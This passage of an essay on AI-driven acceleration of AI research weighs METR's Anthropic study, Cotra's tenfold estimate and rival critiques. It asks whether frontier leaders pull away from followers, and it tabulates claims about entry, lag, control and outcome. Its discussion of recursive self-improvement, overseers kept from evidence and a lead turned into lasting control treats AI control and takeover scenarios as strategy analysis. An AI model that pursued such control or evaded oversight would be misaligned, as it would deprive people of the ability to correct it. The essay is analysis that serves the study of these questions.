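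Anthropic gave METR unusual access to study how much AI was speeding up its research. METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors.)

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what a doubling in the pace of improvement in ability would imply. Ability depends on both training compute and methods, so if compute grows as before, methods must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the amount of work must have risen by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also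 run out sooner, so Cotra guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff at the company informally estimate 12 times. Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers would also buy more computing power for their experiments. Allowing for this cuts AI's share to less than half. In his formula, tripling that computing power would speed up progress by 64% even if nobody worked any faster. This is a good reason to doubt Cotra's tenfold figure, but it does little to improve the prospects of followers, who are short of chips.

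In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have been late to large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found that reasoning models drove the acceleration on three of the four measures it examined. Nostalgebraist's suggestion is harder to reconcile with the pull-away view, because followers can adopt reinforcement learning too, and many have.

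Google DeepMind's evidence is mixed. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported the company's finding that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. In an interview published on 29 November and reported by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The index is better evidence than a remark in an interview, but it is older.

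Outside the companies, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected public records of progress on seven problems, including chess programs, data compression and the training of small models. None showed clear acceleration by August, although AI had contributed to progress on two. The leaders' secret methods may be improving faster, but nobody can confirm that from public records.

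Even if the frontier really is accelerating, the leaders may not be pulling away, because followers may be accelerating too. Suppose the frontier gains 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a follower is four months behind. If only the leader doubles its speed, the follower is eight months behind a year later. If both double their speed at the same time, the gap in points stays the same and the lag falls to two months. If the follower speeds up four months after the leader, the lag stays at four months and the gap in points doubles. Publicly measured lags did not clearly grow during 2026, so either followers sped up too, or the leaders' extra progress is mostly in models they haven't released.

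It is also uncertain whether faster research will keep speeding up further research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling rules out the strongest versions of the claim that a shortage of computing for experiments would prevent any large speed-up. But he still considers it plausible that such a shortage will slow progress later.

### What happens to the four claims

The table shows what each view implies about the four parts of the few-projects assumption.

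| Claim | Commodity view | Catch-up view | Pull-away view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry: only a few can reach the frontier | False | True of the newest models | True, and the number will fall |
| Lag: others stay far enough behind | False | True only for tasks that take months | Increasingly true |
| Control: the few can contain and be overseen | False | False for anything they release | Possible for models they withhold |
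| Outcome: what the leaders do first decides | False | True of some dangers | True |

The entry claim has survived in a looser form. Chinese developers disproved the strictest version, but none of the successful newcomers was small. The commodity view is right that anyone can obtain a good model, but not everyone can make the next one. People on all sides could accept this description of 2026, but they disagree about whether a tenfold shortage of compute will matter more or less in future. That depends partly on how much followers can save through distillation.

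The catch-up and pull-away views disagree about the lag, and the evidence so far fits the catch-up view best. Open models are months behind. That lead is too short for plans that need several years, but long enough for a company to fix flaws in important software. Lambert expects the lag to stay about the same, although he thinks distillation is becoming less useful as models learn more from their own attempts at tasks. If he is right about distillation, followers will need more compute of their own, which gives some support to the pull-away view.

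The control claim has weakened the most, because of both published weights and distillation of closed models. It is stronger for models that stay inside a company, as Anthropic's experience with Mythos suggested. But a company that keeps its work secret from rivals may also keep it from its overseers. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

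People who hold the pull-away view face a difficulty, because the better the leaders keep their methods from spreading, the longer their lead will last and the less everyone else can check how the leaders use it.

The outcome claim is the hardest to test, because nobody has yet used a lead in AI to gain lasting control over anything comparable to a country or the world economy. The rise in cyberattacks in autumn 2026 is evidence against its broadest form, since some attackers used cheap open models and the leaders' caution couldn't stop them. But it provides little evidence about whether the first company to automate AI research could decide the future for everyone else. The commodity and pull-away views disagree most on this question, and more benchmark scores won't settle it. People who worry mainly about abilities with a fixed threshold will expect many developers and users to matter,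 while those who worry about a contest for power will expect even a small advantage to be decisive.

Gundlach and colleagues describe a possibility between these positions. They think there may be a "governance window", during which a few organisations have much better models than everyone else and can work out how to handle them safely. It would also let those organisations gather power.

### Did anyone hold the version that failed?

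Diffusion has clearly refuted one version of the few-projects picture, in which a handful of companies could reach a level of ability, keep it to themselves for years, and decide who used it. Few early writers argued for this. Bostrom allowed for many competing projects and thought the leader would typically be a few months to a few years ahead. The lags in 2026 are at the low end of that range.

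Yudkowsky leaned towards a takeoff in which an improvement to one AI system was useless to another. Hanson expected useful knowledge to leak, and he has been closer to right so far. Developers have copied one another's designs, trained models on the outputs of one another's models and built on one another's weights. But Yudkowsky accepted in 2013 that systems might share improvements easily, and his argument was mainly about machines that do their own research.

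People who argued from the cost of training were right about the price of frontier runs, but their argument didn't address what would happen to the weights. The version of the few-projects assumption that failed was more often an unstated premise of practical plans, such as a fixed compute threshold or a campaign aimed at one company. But Sastry and colleagues had warned that algorithmic progress would limit control over compute, and Seger and colleagues had expected weights to leak.

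Bostrom's own argument has barely been tested, because it concerns what happens after an AI takes over most of the work of improving itself. If Cotra's estimate is right, Anthropic may be getting close to that point, with its nearest rivals no more than a few months behind.
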